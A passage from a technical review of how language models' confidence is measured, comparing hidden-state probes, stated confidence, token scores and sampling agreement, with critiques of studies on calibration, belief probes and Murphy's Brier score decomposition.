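On the main test set, the Eternis probe and stated confidence had almost identical AUROCs (0.756 and 0.758), so the probe was no better at telling right forecasts from wrong ones. It was better calibrated. The probe's numbers matched the success rate, whereas the model was right only 70% of the time when it stated about 93%, and 44% of the time when it stated 75%. But the probe had been trained on thousands of forecasts labeled right or wrong, and stated confidence had not been corrected with any. The same labels could be used to improve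 the calibration of stated confidence, by replacing 93% with 70% and 75% with 44%, without looking inside the model.

Sarfati and colleagues conclude that the model is overconfident more because it misreports its confidence than because it lacks self-knowledge, and they suggest training models to state what the probe outputs. The Eternis result doesn't establish this, because the information missing from the model's stated confidence may have come from the labels used to train the probe. The GLM results support the conclusion better. The probes' AUROCs were about 0.10 higher than those of stated confidence, and for GLM-4.5-Air the gain remained after the researchers removed forecasts whose reasoning had already mentioned a probability. For GLM-4.7-Flash, the gain that remained after a similar check could be due to chance.

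A test on mathematics was a fairer comparison because the researchers also used labels to correct the competing measures. They trained probes on one set of problems and tested them on harder competition problems. For Qwen3-8B, the probe had an AUROC of 0.894, against 0.752 for the best alternative, a token score. The probe was still ahead (0.929 against 0.865) after they trained the model to state calibrated confidence, so the hidden states did contain information about correctness that the other measures lacked. After that training, however, corrected stated confidence was better calibrated than the probe, with an ECE of 0.125 against 0.143.

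Even a good probe may measure the difficulty of a question more than confidence in a particular answer. The Eternis probes already had an AUROC of about 0.76 when applied to the hidden states at the end of the prompt, before any reasoning. The model made ten forecasts for each question, and the probe's score at that point is the same for all ten, so it can separate easy questions from hard ones but not right forecasts from wrong ones on the same question. Difficulty depends partly on the supplied news articles. The model was right 86 to 94% of the time when they mentioned the correct answer and 26 to 33% of the time when they didn't, so a probe that detected articles likely to contain the answer would do well.

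Probe readings respond to changes in the evidence. When the researchers removed a real article or inserted a misleading one, the probe's output moved in the same direction as the model's stated probability in 84% of cases. They call the probe a lie detector because it moved in many cases where the written reasoning ignored the missing article, but that name is too strong. The stated probability had moved too, so the change was not hidden.

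### Detecting an error without predicting failure

Goel and colleagues show how much a probe's result depends on the labels used to train it. They gave five versions of small open models multi-step arithmetic problems and planted a wrong result in an earlier step. The wrong result might be one too high, ten times too large, or in hours instead of minutes. They then trained a probe to tell conversations with a planted error from clean ones.

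In every model, the probe detected planted errors with an AUROC above 0.98. But among the conversations with an error, it could not predict which ones would end in a failure caused by the error (AUROC 0.47 to 0.53, where guessing gives 0.50). The models almost never expressed doubt in their answers. When asked for a confidence figure, they gave values near the two ends of the scale, and the error rates at the two ends were indistinguishable.

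Goel and colleagues describe this as knowing without saying. But they trained their probe to detect errors, not to predict failures, so the hidden states may contain information about failure that the probe was not trained to detect. The figures for failure are also imprecise, because the ordinary models solved at most 31% of the problems even without a planted error, which left few correct answers that an error could change.

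It is also unclear how much of the probes' accuracy depended on the models' own computation. At layer 0, a hidden state is the fixed vector for its token, before the model has combined any information. A probe that averaged these vectors over the whole prompt reached an AUROC of about 0.91, so much of the evidence of an error was available from the words and numbers alone, without checking the arithmetic.

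The researchers trained the probe on four types of error and tested it on the fifth, and the AUROC stayed above 0.91 in every case. Even for results that were only one too high, which leave few obvious signs, it was between 0.92 and 0.99. This makes it unlikely that the probe had just memorised what each type of error looks like. It could still have relied on a clue shared by all the types, such as correct results being round numbers more often than wrong ones.

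In a further experiment, the models redid any step that the probe flagged. The share of conversations with a flagged step fell from nearly all to about a third, but accuracy did not improve, so whatever the probe detected was probably not the main cause of the wrong answers.

### Following one probe through a conversation

A probe trained in one situation can also measure something different in another. Tran trained a probe on a model's first answers to short factual questions, then froze the probe's weights and applied it after the user had replied. Sometimes the user only asked again or agreed, and sometimes supplied an answer.

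On Qwen2.5-7B, the probe's output rose by 0.38 on average when the user asked again and the model stayed wrong, which should not happen if the probe measures truth. The output rose by 0.64 when the user supplied the correct answer and the model adopted it, and fell when the user talked the model out of a correct answer. Tran concludes that the probe follows the answer the model keeps, not the truth.

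The probe's output rose on repeated mistakes in all 24 combinations of model and question set, but this count is misleading because Tran had trained each probe on the questions used in the test. A probe that fits its training questions perfectly gives their wrong answers scores close to zero, so almost any later change in the hidden state can only raise the score. When Tran repeated the test with questions left out of the probe's training, the output still rose on Qwen2.5-7B (by 0.32) and, less strongly, on Llama-3-8B (by 0.20 after a repeated question and 0.12 after agreement). It barely changed on Qwen2-7B, varied in direction on Qwen2.5-14B, and fell on Mistral and Phi-4.

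The result for Qwen2.5-7B has at least two possible explanations. The probe may respond to the model's tendency to keep its answer, or it may respond to the answer's place in the conversation, since it was trained only on first answers. Tran tried to separate these explanations by probing the answers again without the earlier conversation, but the method failed a check because it didn't reproduce the original hidden states closely enough. Either way, the probe became worse at predicting correctness, with its AUROC on unseen questions falling from 0.848 for first answers to 0.649 after users had argued for a wrong answer.

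### Do probes reveal beliefs?

Many researchers hope that probes will reveal what a model believes, regardless of its output. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) give a reason to inspect a model's hidden states, which is that the methods economists use to measure people's beliefs don't carry over well to models. An experimenter can promise to pay a model under a scoring rule, but the model can't receive the money and may not care about it.

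Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) had earlier raised the best-known objection to these probes in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*. They rebuilt a method by Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell, who had trained small neural networks on hidden states to tell true statements from false ones. The rebuilt probes were right about 81 to 83% of statements about science, despite being trained on other subjects. When Levinstein and Herrmann negated some of the statements, changing "The earth orbits the sun" to "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", accuracy dropped to between 37 and 41%, worse than guessing. A probe that responded to whether "earth" and "orbits the sun" belong together would behave this way, because the negated statement contains the same pair.

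They next trained new probes on the original science statements and on 550 negated statements about companies. Accuracy on negated science statements rose only to 53–60%. The probes had apparently learned some feature that accompanies truth in ordinary statements but not in negated ones.

More varied training data can fix the problem with negation, but Levinstein and Herrmann see a deeper problem. Researchers can label only settled claims, and for those claims truth coincides with many other properties, such as being easy to verify online or being what most Westerners believe. Researchers therefore cannot tell from the labels whether a probe has detected truth or one of these other properties. The difference would show up on disputed or unsettled questions, but nobody has reliable labels for those.

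This objection is more serious for claims about belief than for everyday use. A developer can use a probe to decide which answers to trust as long as it predicts correctness on the questions users will ask, even if it doesn't detect a belief. But showing that a model says one thing and believes another requires a probe that does detect belief.

Herrmann and Levinstein later proposed four requirements for calling an internal state belief-like, each of which can be met to a greater or lesser degree. The state should be accurate on questions where the model ought to know the answer. It should be coherent, so that a statement gets the opposite reading from its negation and the same reading as a paraphrase. It should be uniform, meaning that one method of reading it works across subjects. And the model should use it to produce its output.

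Researchers have several ways to check whether a probe only reflects its labels. Control tasks, which John Hewitt and Percy Liang introduced in 2019, repeat the training with random labels. If the probe does nearly as well, its success comes from its capacity to fit data. The probes of Sarfati and colleagues passed a test of this kind, since versions with random labels performed near chance. For three of Tran's models, however, between 29 and 59% of the probes with shuffled labels matched or exceeded the real probe's rise. Passing doesn't answer Levinstein and Herrmann's objection, because shuffling the labels breaks their link with easy verification as well as their link with truth. Comparing a probe with a text classifier has a similar limit, since it can rule out clues in the wording but not other properties that the model represents.

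Transfer tests address the objection more directly, because a feature that merely accompanies truth in one set of statements may not accompany it in another. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) cites Levinstein and Herrmann's criticism as its reason for prioritising performance on unfamiliar data. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark found a direction for truth that carried over between different kinds of factual statement. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) used their method to train probes on plain text and applied them to statements in chat format, where the AUROC was 0.92 on Llama 3.3 70B and 0.99 on Qwen3 8B. The paper cautions that such probes may track how coherent or likely a statement is, not whether the model believes it.

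Probes transfer less well between tasks that differ more. *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?* (2026) found that the directions marking correct answers in different tasks are nearly at right angles to one another, so a probe trained on one task detects almost none of the signal in another. This suggests that models have no single internal signal of correctness that a probe could use on every task, although a probe trained on many tasks at once might combine several signals.

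Even when a probe transfers well, it may have learned the rules that annotators used to label the data. *Grounding Probes* (2026) trained probes on annotators' judgements of whether a response was supported by its source documents, and the annotators followed the same rules for the training and test data. The probes also did well on questions from a different dataset, scoring between 0.84 and 0.94, which makes it less likely that they had learned those rules.

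Neither control tasks nor transfer tests can show that a model uses what the probe finds. For that, researchers have to intervene. They add a multiple of the probe's direction to the hidden state while the model is running,

$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

and see whether the output changes as expected. If a push toward "correct" makes a model more willing to give its answer, the direction affects that decision. No change would suggest that the model ignores it. A large push can also disturb the model in unrelated ways, so researchers need to compare it with pushes of the same size in random directions.

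Neither Goel and colleagues nor Tran ran such a test, and both limit their claims accordingly. Tran describes one by Kumaran, who changed how often a model withheld its answers by pushing its hidden states along a direction specific to stated confidence. This is evidence that the model uses something linked to the confidence it reports. The result may not apply to probes for correctness, since Miao and Ungar found that the direction for stated confidence is nearly perpendicular to the one that predicts accuracy.

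## Does asking for confidence change the model's internal state?

Asking a model for a confidence figure gives it more text to process, unlike using a linear probe, so asking before the model answers can change the answer. Even when the request comes after the answer, it still matters whether the model already had an estimate of its confidence or forms one only when asked.

### The order of request and answer

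Each hidden state depends only on the text up to that point. If $h_i^{(\ell)}$ is the hidden state of token $i$ at layer $\ell$, then

$$h_i^{(\ell)} = F_\ell\bigl(h_1^{(\ell-1)}, \dots, h_i^{(\ell-1)}\bigr)$$

At layer 0, the hidden state at position $i$ depends only on token $i$ and its position. In a model with causal attention, each later layer updates that state using only positions 1 to $i$, so the state never depends on later tokens. If an answer ends at token 50 and the request for confidence starts at token 51, the request cannot change anything the model computed while writing the answer.

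Researchers use at least three orders:

| Order | Can the request affect the answer? | What can the figure take into account? |
|---|---|---|
| Answer, request, figure | No | The finished answer |
| Request, answer, figure | Yes | The finished answer |
| Request, figure, answer | Yes | Only the question |

When a model states its confidence before its answer, the figure becomes part of the input for the answer, so a model that has just stated 30% may answer differently from one that has stated 90%.

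Asking for confidence after an answer keeps the request from affecting that answer, but not later ones in the same conversation. If a researcher asks ten questions and requests a confidence figure after each answer, the first request comes before the other nine answers and can affect them. People may answer a question already expecting to rate their confidence, but a later request can't influence a model's answer unless the earlier text hints at it.

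### Confidence before the request

*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model forms its confidence only when asked for it. The experiments mainly used trivia questions and Gemma 3 27B, which has 62 layers. Each prompt contained a question and the model's answer from an earlier run, then asked the model to rate its confidence with one of ten labels, from "No chance" to "Almost certain". The researchers focused on two tokens: the line break just after the answer, and the colon at the end of the prompt, where the model produces its label.

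The prompt's instructions about confidence came after the line break. Up to that point, the model had processed only an opening sentence, which said that it would see a question and an answer it had given before, followed by the question and answer themselves. Any confidence-related information at the line break therefore arose without a request, although the opening sentence may have suggested that some kind of review would follow.

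In the first experiment, the researchers tried to change the confidence label by altering a single hidden state. They calculated the average state for 25 questions labelled "Almost certain" and for 25 labelled "No chance", subtracted the second average from the first, and added a small multiple of the difference to the state at one token. At the line break, this raised or lowered stated confidence, most strongly at layers 21 to 25. At the final colon, it worked best at layers 30 to 35. It had no effect at the token after the line break or at the last token before the answer, which determines how the answer begins. The larger changes moved the states slightly outside their usual range, but general disruption is an unlikely explanation because changes of the same size had no effect at the token after the line break.

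Next, Kumaran and colleagues hid the answer by replacing its tokens' vectors with averages from other questions. This reduced high confidence to the lowest label. They then restored one original hidden state at a time. Restoring the state at the line break at layer 25 recovered 24% of the lost confidence, while restoring the state at the next token recovered none. In a third experiment, they left the answer intact and replaced the state at the line break with an average over other questions. This changed some of the labels, which suggests that the model normally uses that state.

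These results could also occur if the model stored the answer itself at the line break and evaluated it later. To test this, the researchers took the state at the line break from one question and inserted it into another. Inserting a state from a low-confidence question into a high-confidence one lowered the confidence label, and the reverse swap raised it. Swaps between questions with similar confidence had much less effect, although they also brought in information about a different answer. The state therefore contains information about confidence that carries over from one question to another.

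Finally, they traced the route by preventing some tokens from drawing on others. With the ten-label prompt, the results were:

| Blocked connection | Share of labels that changed |
|---|---|
| Final colon to the question and answer | about 10% |
| Final colon to the token after the line break (a control) | about 10% |
| All later tokens to the line break | 20% |
| All later tokens to the answer | 70% |
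| All later tokens except the line break to the answer | 40% |

Information about the answer evidently reaches the final colon indirectly. The route was clearer with a much shorter prompt, which had few tokens between the answer and the colon. Blocking the colon's access to the line break changed about 21% of the ratings, and blocking the line break's access to the answer changed about 20%. The second effect appeared six to eight layers earlier, as expected if information travels from the answer to the line break and then to the colon.

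Kumaran and colleagues go too far when they say that these experiments rule out the model computing its confidence when asked. In the last row of the table, the line break was the only route from the answer to the label, and 40% of the labels still changed, so some of the information must take other routes in normal use. The ten-label prompt has more than a hundred tokens of instructions after the line break, and the model may partly assess the answer while processing them. The researchers themselves describe storage at the line break as the dominant route, not the only one.

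The stored information includes more than the answer's token probabilities. Six summaries of those probabilities together explained 10% of the variation in stated confidence, and the hidden state at the line break explained a further 38%. Probes also detected confidence-related information at the token after the line break, where the interventions had no effect, so a probe can evidently detect information where the model makes little use of it.

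The experiments do not quite show that the model assesses an answer while writing it. The researchers pasted in answers from the earlier run, and they argue that this produces the same hidden states as writing the answer. That is true only if all the preceding text is the same, but the earlier prompt began with the instructions about confidence and the later one did not. Those instructions could also have influenced which answers the model gave.

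The earlier run provides an unplanned test of whether the position of the instructions affects the ratings. The model rated the same answers to the same questions in both runs, once with the instructions at the start and once with them after the answer. The two sets of ratings correlated at 0.63, so one explains only about 40% of the variation in the other. The model always chose its most likely token, so random sampling did not cause the difference. Moving the instructions, along with the other small changes to the prompt, altered many of the ratings. The correlation cannot show whether the move changed the model's assessment of the answer or only how it expressed that assessment.

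The main results held for a 0–100 scale, for mathematics and multiple-choice questions, and for the smaller Qwen 2.5 7B. They held only partly for Magistral Small, a 24-billion-parameter model that reasons before answering. Restoring or swapping the state at the line break affected Magistral's confidence, but replacing that state with an average did not. Probes detected similar information throughout the later part of the reasoning, so the model may have been able to use other copies of it.

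### Where inflated figures come from

A model can report inflated confidence even when its internal estimate is reasonable. In *Wired for Overconfidence*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) looked for the parts of a model that raise the reported confidence. They tested Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.2, using instruction-tuned versions with about 3 billion parameters each. Each model answered a factual question and then, in a separate turn, stated its confidence from 0 to 99.

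The researchers took questions that a model had got wrong and replaced its answer with the correct one. They measured the effect on the logits at the final token of the prompt, just before the model stated a figure:

$$D = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{H}|}\sum_{c\in\mathcal{H}} x_c \;-\; \frac{1}{|\mathcal{L}|}\sum_{c\in\mathcal{L}} x_c$$

Here $\mathcal{H}$ is a set of high numbers such as 80 and 90, $\mathcal{L}$ is a set of low numbers such as 10 and 20, and $x_c$ is the logit of the first token of number $c$. A larger $D$ means a stronger preference for high numbers. Changes in $D$ correlated fairly closely with changes in stated confidence (0.82 and 0.73 in the two models).

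Zhao and colleagues kept the cases where inserting the correct answer sharply reduced $D$, which meant the model was much more confident in its own mistake than in the correct answer. They then searched for the connections that produced this difference. In Qwen2.5, the 3,000 most important of about 528,000 connections reproduced at least 70% of the effect. Removing the top 3,000 connections from either model eliminated 74 to 79% of the preference for high figures. The most important components were in the middle and late layers, and most of them recurred across different sets of questions.

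The researchers call these components an overconfidence circuit, but a follow-up test suggests a more specific description. They replaced Qwen2.5's wrong answers with four kinds of alternative. When the model had wrongly said that someone was an architect, for example, these were:

| Replacement | Example | Average change in $D$ |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | politician | −8.50 |
| Correct answer in other words | political leader | −8.24 |
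| Plausible wrong answer | priest | −7.71 |
| Unrelated phrase | board game | −8.68 |

The preference for high figures fell by about the same amount every time. The circuit therefore seems to respond to whether the model gave the answer, and hardly at all to whether the answer is correct. Kim and Kang's models showed a milder form of this preference when they rated their own mistakes above another model's.

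This finding may not hold for stated confidence in general, because Zhao and colleagues deliberately chose mistakes that the model rated far above the correct answer. When they repeated the search on cases where the correct answer raised confidence, they found a different circuit that shared none of the ten most important components. The models therefore also have components through which a correct answer can raise stated confidence.

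Disabling the ten most important components in Llama 3.2 reduced its ECE on one set of questions from 0.570 to 0.018. A milder intervention gave a higher ECE (0.063) but a better Brier score (0.146 against 0.161). The answers were the same in both cases, so the stronger intervention had probably also removed information that helps separate right answers from wrong ones. The components seem both to help the model report its confidence and to inflate it.

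The wording of the request also mattered. With three other phrasings, such as "How certain are you that it is correct?", six to eight of the top ten components stayed the same, and the average fall in $D$ ranged from 3.4 to 10.6. The request came after the answer, so the inflation cannot have changed the answer. The inflation looks like misreporting, although tests that alter only the final token's states cannot show whether some of it was already present in earlier states.

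### Rating and solving in one prompt

Evidence about confidence requests that come before the answer is harder to interpret. In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar (2026) compared three prompts: one only to solve a problem, one to rate confidence without solving the problem, and a joint prompt to do both. They recorded hidden states at the end of each prompt in Llama, Qwen and Mistral models with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

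Miao and Ungar trained one probe to predict how often the model would solve a problem over 50 attempts, and another to predict its stated confidence. Both worked fairly well. In the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, the cosine between the two probes' weight vectors stayed below 0.04 at every layer, so the two directions were almost perpendicular. They conclude that the model represents its accuracy and its stated confidence separately.

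The cosine alone is weak evidence for this, because almost any two unrelated directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular. The cosine between two random directions in $d$ dimensions averages zero, with a standard deviation of about $1/\sqrt{d}$. A hidden state in this model has 3,584 numbers, so the standard deviation is about 0.017 and about 95% of random pairs would fall between −0.033 and 0.033. A cosine below 0.04 shows that the weights have little in common, but two random directions would usually give a cosine that small too.

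Perpendicular weights can even give closely related predictions. Suppose that one probe uses only the first number in a hidden state and another uses only the second. Their weight vectors are exactly perpendicular, but if the two numbers have a correlation of 0.9, so do the probes' outputs. In general, for weights $v_1$ and $v_2$ and hidden states with covariance matrix $\Sigma$, the correlation between the outputs is

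$$r = \frac{v_1^\top \Sigma\, v_2}{\sqrt{(v_1^\top \Sigma\, v_1)(v_2^\top \Sigma\, v_2)}}$$

which can be far from zero when the cosine is zero.

Miao and Ungar recognised part of this problem and ran further tests with ten directions each for accuracy and confidence. The average angle between the two sets was 76 to 80 degrees, about the same as the 79 degrees for random sets. In a more informative test, they removed the ten accuracy directions from the hidden states, and the confidence probe kept 96 to 99% of its predictive power. When they removed the ten confidence directions instead, the accuracy probe kept 72 to 96%. Removing a probe's own directions left it with almost no predictive power, so the ten directions did capture the relevant information. These results are reasonable evidence that the two quantities are largely separate, though not completely, since some combinations of the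 two sets had correlations of up to 0.40.

Miao and Ungar also claim that asking for a solution and a rating together reverses the relation between accuracy and confidence, a reversal they call the "reasoning contamination effect". They used a simpler kind of direction here, the average hidden state for high-confidence cases minus the average for low-confidence cases, and likewise for accuracy. With the prompt that asked only for a rating, the cosine between the two directions reached +0.26 at layer 21. With the joint prompt, it was negative at every layer and reached −0.63 at layer 15.

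These figures do not show a change from the earlier 0.04, because the two methods can give very different results on the same hidden states. A difference between averages, $\delta$, includes every feature on which the two groups differ. A fitted probe gives less weight to features that vary a lot within the groups. For two groups with the same covariance, its weights are roughly

$$v \propto (\Sigma + \lambda I)^{-1}\delta$$

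where $\lambda$ is the strength of the ridge penalty. Suppose that the differences between averages are $(1, 0.5, 0)$ for accuracy and $(-1, 0, 0.5)$ for confidence. Their cosine is −0.80. If the first feature has a variance of 100 and the other two a variance of 1, then without a penalty the probe weights are proportional to $(0.01, 0.5, 0)$ and $(-0.01, 0, 0.5)$, and their cosine is almost zero. A single prominent feature could produce a strongly negative cosine in this way. If long problems were harder but received higher ratings, for example, the length of the problem would push the two directions apart.

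The figures of +0.26 and −0.63 are comparable in this respect, although they come from different layers. Reasoning cannot have caused the change, because the joint prompt asked for the rating before the solution, and Miao and Ungar took the hidden states from the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything. The difference must come from the text of the prompts, which also ended differently. The rating prompt ended with "Confidence:", so the model was about to produce a number, while the joint prompt ended with a description of how to format the answer. Hidden states at such different points could differ a great deal even if the request had no effect on the model's estimate of its accuracy.

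The experiment therefore shows that hidden states depend on the prompt, but it doesn't isolate the effect of asking for confidence. A fairer test would change only the instruction before the problem and record the hidden state at the same token in both conditions, such as the last token of the problem.

### Removing the request

Zhang and colleagues took a more direct approach by removing the request for confidence from the eight fixed-option tasks described earlier. They compared the models' accuracy and the token scores of the chosen options with and without the request. Accuracy is scaled so that 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

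| Models and prompt | Accuracy | Average token score | ECE of token score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base, first version of the request | 0.405 | 0.569 | 0.140 |
| Base, second version of the request | 0.413 | 0.596 | 0.129 |
| Base, no request | 0.405 | 0.617 | 0.122 |
| Instruction-tuned, request | 0.367 | 0.875 | 0.286 |
| Instruction-tuned, no request | 0.370 | 0.881 | 0.294 |

None of the differences in accuracy was statistically significant, and in the instruction-tuned models no other measure changed significantly either. In the base models, asking for confidence lowered the average token score by two to five points, and one version of the request made calibration slightly worse. The two versions differed by almost three points, so the way of asking mattered about as much as whether the researchers asked.

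This is the best evidence that a request for confidence before the answer has little effect, but it only covers averages. If the request turned 5% of the answers from right to wrong and another 5% from wrong to right, accuracy would stay the same even though 10% of the answers had changed. The averages are also uncertain. For the instruction-tuned models, the reported statistics are compatible with a true change in accuracy of a few points in either direction, though they make a shift of more than about two points in the average token score unlikely.

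The comparison does not perfectly isolate the effect of asking for confidence either. Zhang and colleagues say they kept everything else the same, but the sample prompts differ in other ways. When asked for confidence, the instruction-tuned models received a long set of directions, including instructions not to explain and to choose the closest option if unsure. When not asked, they received little more than a sentence about the format. A cleaner test would change only the request for confidence and count how many individual answers change. It would also need a comparison with an equally long but irrelevant instruction, because any rewording can change some answers.

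The small effects here are mostly consistent with Kim and Kang's experiments, even though context had large effects on token scores there. The largest change in those experiments came from the instruction to give a short guess, and adding a request for a probability made only a modest further difference. Zhang and colleagues always asked for a single option letter, whether or not they also asked for confidence, so the model had little freedom in how to word its answer. Asking for confidence could still have a larger effect on open questions, where it may also affect how the model phrases its answer.

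### Reasoning before the report

Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer. This text changes the hidden states behind the confidence report, because the model can draw on it at every later token. Podolak and Verma (2025), in *Read Your Own Mind*, measured the effect in a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek R1, using 270 questions. They controlled the length of the reasoning by cutting it off at a fixed point or, if the model stopped early, adding "Wait," to make it continue. The model then gave an answer and its confidence as a percentage. For comparison, they calculated semantic entropy from ten short answers without reasoning, which took about 200 tokens in total.

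| Questions | Method | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts | Stated confidence, no reasoning | 0.51 | 0.66 |
| Facts | Stated confidence, 200 tokens of reasoning | 0.53 | 0.84 |
| Facts | Semantic entropy | 0.47 | 0.89 |
| Mathematics | Stated confidence, no reasoning | 0.27 | 0.59 |
| Mathematics | Stated confidence, 200 tokens of reasoning | 0.56 | 0.73 |
| Mathematics | Semantic entropy | 0.25 | 0.86 |

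Reasoning made the model's stated confidence much better at separating right answers from wrong ones. The factual questions are the more convincing test because accuracy barely changed, so the improvement came mostly from the confidence figures. In mathematics, reasoning doubled accuracy, so the AUROCs with and without reasoning describe quite different sets of answers. Across all the questions, a few hundred tokens of reasoning lowered average confidence in wrong answers to about 80%, which was still overconfident, while average confidence in right answers stayed near 95%.

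Podolak and Verma's results do not establish their conclusion that the model has no hidden estimate of its confidence to report, and that a reliable figure emerges only after it has written out some alternatives. Without reasoning, DeepSeek R1's AUROC on factual questions was 0.66, well above chance and not far below the 0.71 that Kumaran and colleagues found for Gemma on trivia without reasoning. The interventions on Gemma also showed directly that it draws on information stored before the request. A model that has an internal estimate may still use it poorly, which would also produce a weak report. DeepSeek R1 had also been trained to reason before answering, so its performance without reasoning may be a poor guide to other models.

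In a second experiment, Podolak and Verma gave the written reasoning to another model, GPT-4o mini, and asked which answer DeepSeek would give. The spread of its predictions identified wrong answers about as well as DeepSeek's own confidence did, with an AUROC of 0.84 against 0.85. They argue that the text therefore contains almost all the information about confidence. But the rank correlation between the two measures was only 0.57, so the two measures often differed on individual questions. The original prompt had told DeepSeek to reason about its confidence as well as the answer. One sample of its reasoning includes the remark "My confidence is high", which another model could read and use.

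Reasoning can also make a wrong answer seem more certain, as it usually did in the forecasting study by Sarfati and colleagues. The DeepSeek result may differ because of the type of question, the model, or the prompt, which included instructions to keep reconsidering its confidence and try not to overestimate it.

Adding reasoning to get a better confidence figure may also change the model's answer. On the mathematics questions above, the model was right 56% of the time after 200 tokens of reasoning but only 27% of the time when it answered quickly. Confidence stated after reasoning would therefore be a poor guide to the quick answers.

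## How do the measures compare on the same questions?

Figures from separate papers are a poor basis for choosing a confidence measure, because each paper uses its own models, questions and prompts. A few studies apply several measures to the same questions, but even then the best measure often depends on how the researchers score them. In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy published a formula for splitting the Brier score into parts, which helps to show why.

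### Murphy's decomposition

Suppose that a measure gives $n_k$ answers the same confidence $c_k$, and that a share $a_k$ of them are correct. Their average squared error is

$$(c_k-a_k)^2 + a_k(1-a_k)$$

The term $(c_k-a_k)^2$ disappears when the confidence matches the accuracy. The term $a_k(1-a_k)$ remains even then, and it is small only if nearly all the answers in the group are right or nearly all are wrong. Averaging over every group, with $\bar y$ for the overall accuracy, gives Murphy's formula:

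$$\text{Brier} = \underbrace{\sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}(c_k-a_k)^2}_{\text{reliability}} \;-\; \underbrace{\sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}(a_k-\bar y)^2}_{\text{resolution}} \;+\; \underbrace{\bar y(1-\bar y)}_{\text{uncertainty}}$$

Reliability is calibration error with the gaps squared, so a lower value is better despite the name. Resolution is higher when accuracy differs a lot between the groups. Uncertainty depends only on the overall accuracy and reaches its maximum of 0.25 when half the answers are right. A Brier score of 0.15 is therefore good for a model that is right half the time but poor for one that is right 10% of the time, which would score 0.09 by stating 10% confidence for every answer.

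Siegert's *Simplifying and generalising Murphy’s Brier score decomposition* interprets reliability as how much the Brier score would fall if each confidence figure were replaced with the accuracy of its group. Resolution is how much lower the score of these corrected figures would be than the score from always stating the average accuracy.

A forecaster who always states the average success rate has only one group, in which $c_k = a_k = \bar y$. Reliability and resolution are both zero, so this perfectly calibrated but useless forecast has a Brier score equal to the uncertainty.

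High resolution alone isn't enough either, because resolution doesn't depend on whether right or wrong answers get the higher confidence. *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) points out that a measure giving every right answer 0 and every wrong answer 1 has the highest possible resolution. But its reliability term and Brier score are both 1, the worst possible value.

### Three measures on 842 questions

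Ghosh and colleagues had results from three confidence measures (stated confidence, a probe and sampling agreement) for 842 of their test questions. The models answered 28.15% of these questions correctly. Stated confidence here means the five verbal labels, each converted to a fixed number. The bottom row is calculated from the accuracy alone.

| Measure | ECE (10 bins) | Reliability | Resolution | Brier score |
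|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.033 | 0.002 | 0.032 | 0.171 |
| Probe | 0.034 | 0.002 | 0.052 | 0.152 |
| Sampling agreement | 0.068 | 0.008 | 0.064 | 0.147 |
| Always 28.15% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.202 |

The uncertainty is 0.2815 × 0.7185 = 0.2023. For stated confidence, the unrounded figures give 0.0017 − 0.0316 + 0.2023 = 0.1724, slightly above the reported Brier score of 0.1713. They differ because the formula is exact only when every answer in a bin has the same confidence, as Stephenson, Coelho and Jolliffe show in *Two Extra Components in the Brier Score Decomposition*. Otherwise the Brier score also includes the within-bin variance of confidence, minus twice the within-bin covariance between confidence and correctness. These extra terms add up to a negative number here, so stated confidence must have separated right from wrong answers a little even within bins.

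Sampling agreement has the worst ECE, twice that of the other measures, but the best Brier score. This score is 28% lower than the constant forecast's, compared with 25% lower for the probe and 15% lower for stated confidence. Sampling agreement's extra calibration error adds only 0.006 to its Brier score, while its resolution, which lowers the score, is 0.032 higher than that of stated confidence. Ghosh and colleagues had predicted before the experiment that sampling agreement would be the best calibrated and stated confidence the worst, but the prediction failed. On larger sets of questions, which differed from measure to measure, the three ECEs were between 0.036 and 0.043, too close to tell apart.

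Ghosh and colleagues calibrated the scores separately for each combination of model and question tier before comparing them. The ECEs therefore mainly show how well this correction worked, and the low ECE of stated confidence does not mean that the models stated sensible figures. After the correction, stated confidence stayed at or below 0.50 in nine of the ten combinations that supplied the 842 questions, which made it rather like the constant forecast.

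The models were small and all from one family, and the 842 questions came from only a third of the combinations tested. Those combinations had to pass a check that the probe worked, which favours the probe. On the other hand, the probe was trained on labels for how much the answers varied, not whether they were correct. Sampling agreement took about ten times as much computation to run, and its Brier score was only 0.006 better than the probe's, though the probe also needs repeated samples for its training questions.

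### Weak agreement and the effect of pooling

If the measures were noisy readings of one quantity, they should at least rank the questions similarly. In Ghosh and colleagues' study, the rank correlation between raw stated confidence and the probe was only 0.086 across the test questions. Sampling agreement matched the probe moderately well in most combinations, as expected given the probe's training labels.

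Zhang and colleagues found a similarly weak link between stated confidence and token scores. The correlation between the two measures across questions averaged 0.135 for their 30 models, so one measure typically explained about 2% of the variation in the other. Agreement between the measures doesn't show that either is right. In a task about humorous misspellings of names, the two agreed unusually well even though the models often chose the wrong option. Zhang and colleagues suggest that both measures may have reflected how familiar the names looked.

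After the correction for each combination, Ghosh and colleagues' correlation of 0.086 rose to 0.83. This looks like strong agreement, but it mostly reflects differences in difficulty. The correction moves every figure toward the accuracy of its own combination, so both measures become high on easy tasks and low on hard ones. Suppose that accuracy varies between combinations with a standard deviation of 20 points, and that each measure adds unrelated variation of 9 points within them. The correlation over all the questions is then

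$$r = \frac{20^2}{20^2+9^2} = 0.83$$

even though the two measures are completely unrelated within every combination.

Weather forecasters have the same problem. Hamill and Juras (2006), in *Measuring forecast skill*, simulated two islands where nobody could predict the daily weather, so each forecast was a random draw from the island's usual climate. When they scored both islands together, the forecasts appeared skilful because they reflected that one island was warmer. The apparent skill grew as the climates moved further apart.

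The averages in Zhang and colleagues' study are misleading for a similar reason. When they averaged each measure over all the questions in a setting (one model, task and prompt), the correlation between the averages across settings was 0.483. But instruction-tuned models tended to have higher averages than base models on both measures. The correlation was 0.261 within the base models and −0.005 within the instruction-tuned models.

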